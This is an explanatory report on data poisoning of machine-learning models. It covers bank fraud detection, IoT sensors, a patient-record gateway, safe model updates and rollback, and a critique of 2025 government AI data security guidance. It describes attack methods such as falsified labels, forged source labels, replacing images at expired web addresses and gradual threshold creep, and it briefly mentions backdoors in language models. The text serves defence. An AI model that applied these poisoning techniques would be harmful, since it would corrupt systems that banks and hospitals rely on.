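| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

With few dishonest devices, the method did worse than no defence, probably because it also discarded honest devices. Each such mistake removes all of a device's records. When each device supplied 100 records, the method stopped helping once half the devices were dishonest.

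The same group tried to reduce such mistakes in a follow-up, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018). They first measured how much adding honest records changed accuracy, then discarded a source only if its effect was more than one standard deviation worse than average. If these changes follow a normal distribution, the rule would still discard about 16% of honest sources.

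The follow-up also tests a version that needs no trusted data. It trains on part of each source's records and tests on the rest, excluding test records from the source being checked because they could make that source's false training records look correct. This version helped only while less than 25% of the data was poisoned. Two poisoned sources can also hide each other's false records. In one simulation, accuracy fell from 89% to 78% when the researchers removed device A's false records, because device B had supplied false test records that agreed with them. Rechecking every source after each removal can expose this, but with *k* sources it may take about *k*² training runs instead of *k*.

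Baracaldo and colleagues suggest grouping card payments by account, though they did not test this. The bank simulation had 58,508 customers with an average of eight transfers each, so a bank would have to train 58,508 extra models. As a shortcut for such cases, the follow-up proposes testing each source with only 10 to 20 others. Twenty customers would supply about 160 transfers, with only one or two fraudulent, which is too few to train a fraud detector.

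Grouping by account also mixes a victim's own transfers with the thief's. Grouping by recipient might work better, because a gang has a limited number of money mules and may use each to empty several accounts.

### A gateway for patient records

Chu and Islam (2026), in *TWINGUARD-LITE*, put a check earlier, where information enters a patient's stored digital record. They envision a future "digital twin", a software model of one patient that draws on the medical record and keeps information between sessions. AI agents could propose updates to it. A false update could affect later decisions about the patient and, if a developer trained models on the record, those models too.

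The gateway admits an update only if it passes three checks:

- **Source.** A medication, diagnosis or laboratory result must carry the label of an authorised source.
- **Contradiction.** A new medication must not conflict with one already admitted during the same hospital stay, according to a list of two drug pairs.
- **Patient.** The update must come from the patient whose record it would change.

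Chu and Islam tested it on intensive-care data from 362 people, to which they added artificial attacks. Each of the 20 runs contained about 29,000 proposed updates, 1,090 of them malicious.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Honest updates rejected per run |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 16% | 0 |
| Anomaly detector | 24% | 1,386 |
| Source check alone | 60% | 0 |
| Patient check alone | 30% | 0 |
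| All three checks | 90.5% | 9 |

The statistical detector did badly because the false updates looked like ordinary entries. Every attack that passed the full gateway carried a forged label naming an authorised source. The source check only reads this label and doesn't verify a signature. When the channel that retrieves reference documents could label its false updates as authorised, the gateway admitted 92.9% of them.

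The contradiction check can stop some updates with forged labels, but it also caused every false rejection. These rejections all involved amiodarone and digoxin, which doctors sometimes deliberately prescribe together, using a lower dose of digoxin. Chu and Islam therefore recommend that a clinician review such updates.

The results depend on how the researchers generated the attacks and on their assumption that the gateway always knows which patient an update came from. They tested only protection of the record. They ran no AI agent and trained no model on the admitted records, so the results don't show whether a model that learns from the record would also be protected.

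### A genuine sender can supply false content

A signature proves who sent a record but doesn't prove that the record is true. Suppose a thief took over the customer's account and sent the €480 transfer in the first table. The account number, session, time and amount are all correct, and the bank did apply the label "genuine" under its 30-day rule, so every signature is valid even though the label is false. A wrong diagnosis that coder 27 deliberately enters under their own name would also have a valid signature.

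These attackers are also the most likely to have access. Abtahi and colleagues treat routine insider access as the main route for poisoning healthcare AI, and list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who have it. Chu and Islam acknowledge that authorised evidence may be wrong, and they leave checking its accuracy to clinical review rather than to their gateway.

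Accurate data can still mislead a model. Baracaldo and colleagues describe a factory whose managers release a harmful chemical next to a pollution sensor on days when they expect the city's air to be clean. The sensor measures the chemical correctly and signs the reading, but a model trained on these data may learn that the chemical doesn't affect air quality.

Even an accurate provenance log can't prevent either attack, but it can greatly narrow the search for affected data and models once someone discovers the problem. If the customer disputes the transfer, the bank can look for others sent to the same recipient or from the same device, and find every model version trained on them. If the hospital learns that coder 27 falsified a diagnosis, it can review that coder's other entries without discarding everyone else's.

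### Testing an update before release

Update approval is a set of checks that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. The operator can start with a waiting period for new labels, with the longest wait for labels applied by default.

The operator then needs to test the new version on a protected test set, which is never used for training and whose labels come from independent checks. Few people should be able to change this set, and a signed hash can reveal if anyone does. The set must also be clean from the start. *SAGE* reports that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one poison detector perform worse than chance.

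A test set has to include recent cases too. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicted whether a child or young person with type 1 diabetes would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a given week. They divided data from 496 patients into six batches by date and compared four update policies: retraining on all past data, on the latest batch, on a random sample of past data, or not at all. They tested each version on the next batch, as in real use, and on a fixed group of patients. Together, the two tests show whether the model or the difficulty of the task has changed.

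Retraining on all past data or a random sample worked best, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.64 to 0.65. Using only the latest batch gave 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as never retraining, and tended to widen the differences between groups of patients. Any poisoned records in that batch would also make up a larger share of the training data, although the study did not involve poisoning.

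Between 0% and 7% of predictions changed from one version to the next. Predictions were less stable for girls, older children and patients from poorer or less educated households. By one measure, about 5.4% of patients from lower-income households had unstable predictions, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households. The overall score did not always show these differences, so Bilionis and colleagues recommend monitoring stability and performance separately for each group.

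*Like Oil and Water* (2025) reports that training methods designed to help neglected groups do not reliably distinguish those groups' records from poisoned ones. If a hospital finds that its model performs poorly for a group of patients, giving more weight to the records the model predicts badly could therefore strengthen an attack.

### Why overall accuracy can hide harm to 30 customers

Each simulated attack on the bank had 30 victims among 58,508 customers. Suppose the bank tests a new version on one decision per customer, and that the old version gets 95% of them right. If the new version gets all 30 victims wrong, where the old one was right, and changes nothing else, accuracy falls by

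30 ÷ 58,508 = 0.05 percentage points

or from 95.00% to 94.95%.

Ordinary retraining changes the number of correct decisions by about as much as the attack does. If retraining changes the decisions for 1% of customers, or 585 customers, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or create one, the number of correct decisions typically varies by about √585, or 24. At 7%, the typical variation is 64, more than twice the harm from the attack.

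If the test set contains the thief's earlier transfers, labelled "genuine" by the 30-day rule, the poisoned version can even score higher than a clean one, because accepting those transfers counts as correct.

Dahme observed this kind of hidden damage in a model that identifies vehicles by sound. Changing 48 of about 9,600 labels from "truck" to "car" made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so errors on trucks could not lower overall accuracy by more than 2.7 points. The original model was only slightly more accurate than always answering "car", which would have been right 84.4% of the time. Measuring accuracy separately for each vehicle type would have exposed the attack.

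A bank can likewise measure the share of frauds it catches. If the test set contains 600 frauds and the new version misses 30 more than the old one, detection falls by five percentage points. This check works only if the test set includes frauds similar to the attacker's.

Another option is to run both versions on recent transfers and examine those that only the old one would have flagged. In the example with 585 ordinary changes, about half would be of this kind. With the 30 victims, that makes about 320 cases, of which nearly one in ten is a victim. Calling 50 of these customers at random would reach at least one victim more than 99% of the time, assuming the thief's transfers are among those compared.

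### Limits on change and comparison with older versions

An operator can also reject or review any update that changes too many decisions. If updates without poisoned data change up to 7% of predictions, as in the diabetes study, a lower limit would block some of them. A 7% limit would allow changed decisions for 4,096 of the bank's customers, far more than an attack on 30 customers requires. Separate limits for each customer group or decision type would be stricter.

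Limiting how much each update can change the model also does little against a patient attacker. If each nightly version may raise the largest accepted transfer by 2%, the maximum can grow from €500 to €2,000 in 70 nights. Comparing each version with the one from 30 days earlier would show an increase of 81%. Some of that increase might be genuine drift, but it is large enough to justify a closer look.

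Abtahi and colleagues propose something similar for radiology, where doctors would review scans on which the current model disagrees with the previous two versions. They call the proposal unvalidated. This check would also miss poison that had already reached all three versions.

### Returning to a clean version

Suppose the customer disputes the €480 transfer on 15 April. The transfer entered the training set on 31 March, so 15 nightly versions have learned from the false label. The bank could respond as follows:

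1. Restore the version of 30 March, or an older one if related frauds entered the data earlier.
2. Use the recipient, device and session to find related transfers.
3. Correct their labels and remove them from the customers' spending profiles.
4. Check the labels that depended on the poisoned versions' decisions.
5. Retrain on the corrected data, test the result and release it.

Restoring the old model doesn't by itself repair a spending profile, because the bank stores the profile separately. The fourth step is the largest, because the poisoned versions scored some 47,000 transfers, at about 3,150 a day. The bank can find those transfers only if it recorded which version scored each one.

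The restored version also lacks everything learned since 30 March, including any new fraud schemes, so it should be used only until the corrected one is ready. If the model updates after every sample, deleting a bad record doesn't remove its effect on the parameters. The operator has to return to a copy saved before that record arrived and repeat the later training without it.

### The 2025 government guidance

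*AI Data Security* (2025) gives guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems, mainly for defence contractors, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 22 May 2025, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

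The guidance lists ten general practices, beginning with using reliable sources and recording provenance in a signed, append-only database. Operators should also check data with hashes, sign each revision, process data on trusted infrastructure, control access, encrypt data, store and delete them securely, use privacy-preserving techniques and reassess the risks regularly. The guidance calls for testing whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, so a bank that retrains nightly would need to test every night.

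The guidance describes two attacks on web data, and hashes can detect only the first. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address for as little as $60 and replace the picture. Checking the new picture against a hash of the original reveals the change. Attackers can also edit Wikipedia just before one of its scheduled snapshots, and the guidance cites an estimate that they could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash taken from the snapshot would not reveal these edits, because the text was altered before the hash was computed.

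Researchers have tested some of the recommended measures against poisoning:

| Measure | Evidence from poisoning tests |
|---|---|
| Recording provenance | Grouping by source usually helped with simulated sensors, but not always; untested on bank or hospital data |
| Hashes and signatures | Dahme's check detected a changed label file; they can't detect content that was false from the start |
| Anomaly detection | No consistent benefit in the bank simulation |
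| Filtering before each training run | Worked against conspicuous poison; often made errors worse when poison looked ordinary |
| Combining several models | Proved safe within limits for voting; tested on news headlines |
| Adding clean data | Dilutes some attacks, but made little difference to backdoors in language models |
| Encryption, access control, secure deletion | The studies covered here did not test them against poisoning |

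The guidance presents anomaly detection as more effective than the research suggests. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective when the poisoned samples look normal. The guidance also recommends federated learning for privacy, although this gives each member a way to poison the shared model.

Its advice on telling drift from an attack is also risky for banks. It says that slow changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be attempts to compromise the model. That may hold for crude attacks, but the thief in the bank simulation raised the amounts step by step, and honest customers can change their habits suddenly.
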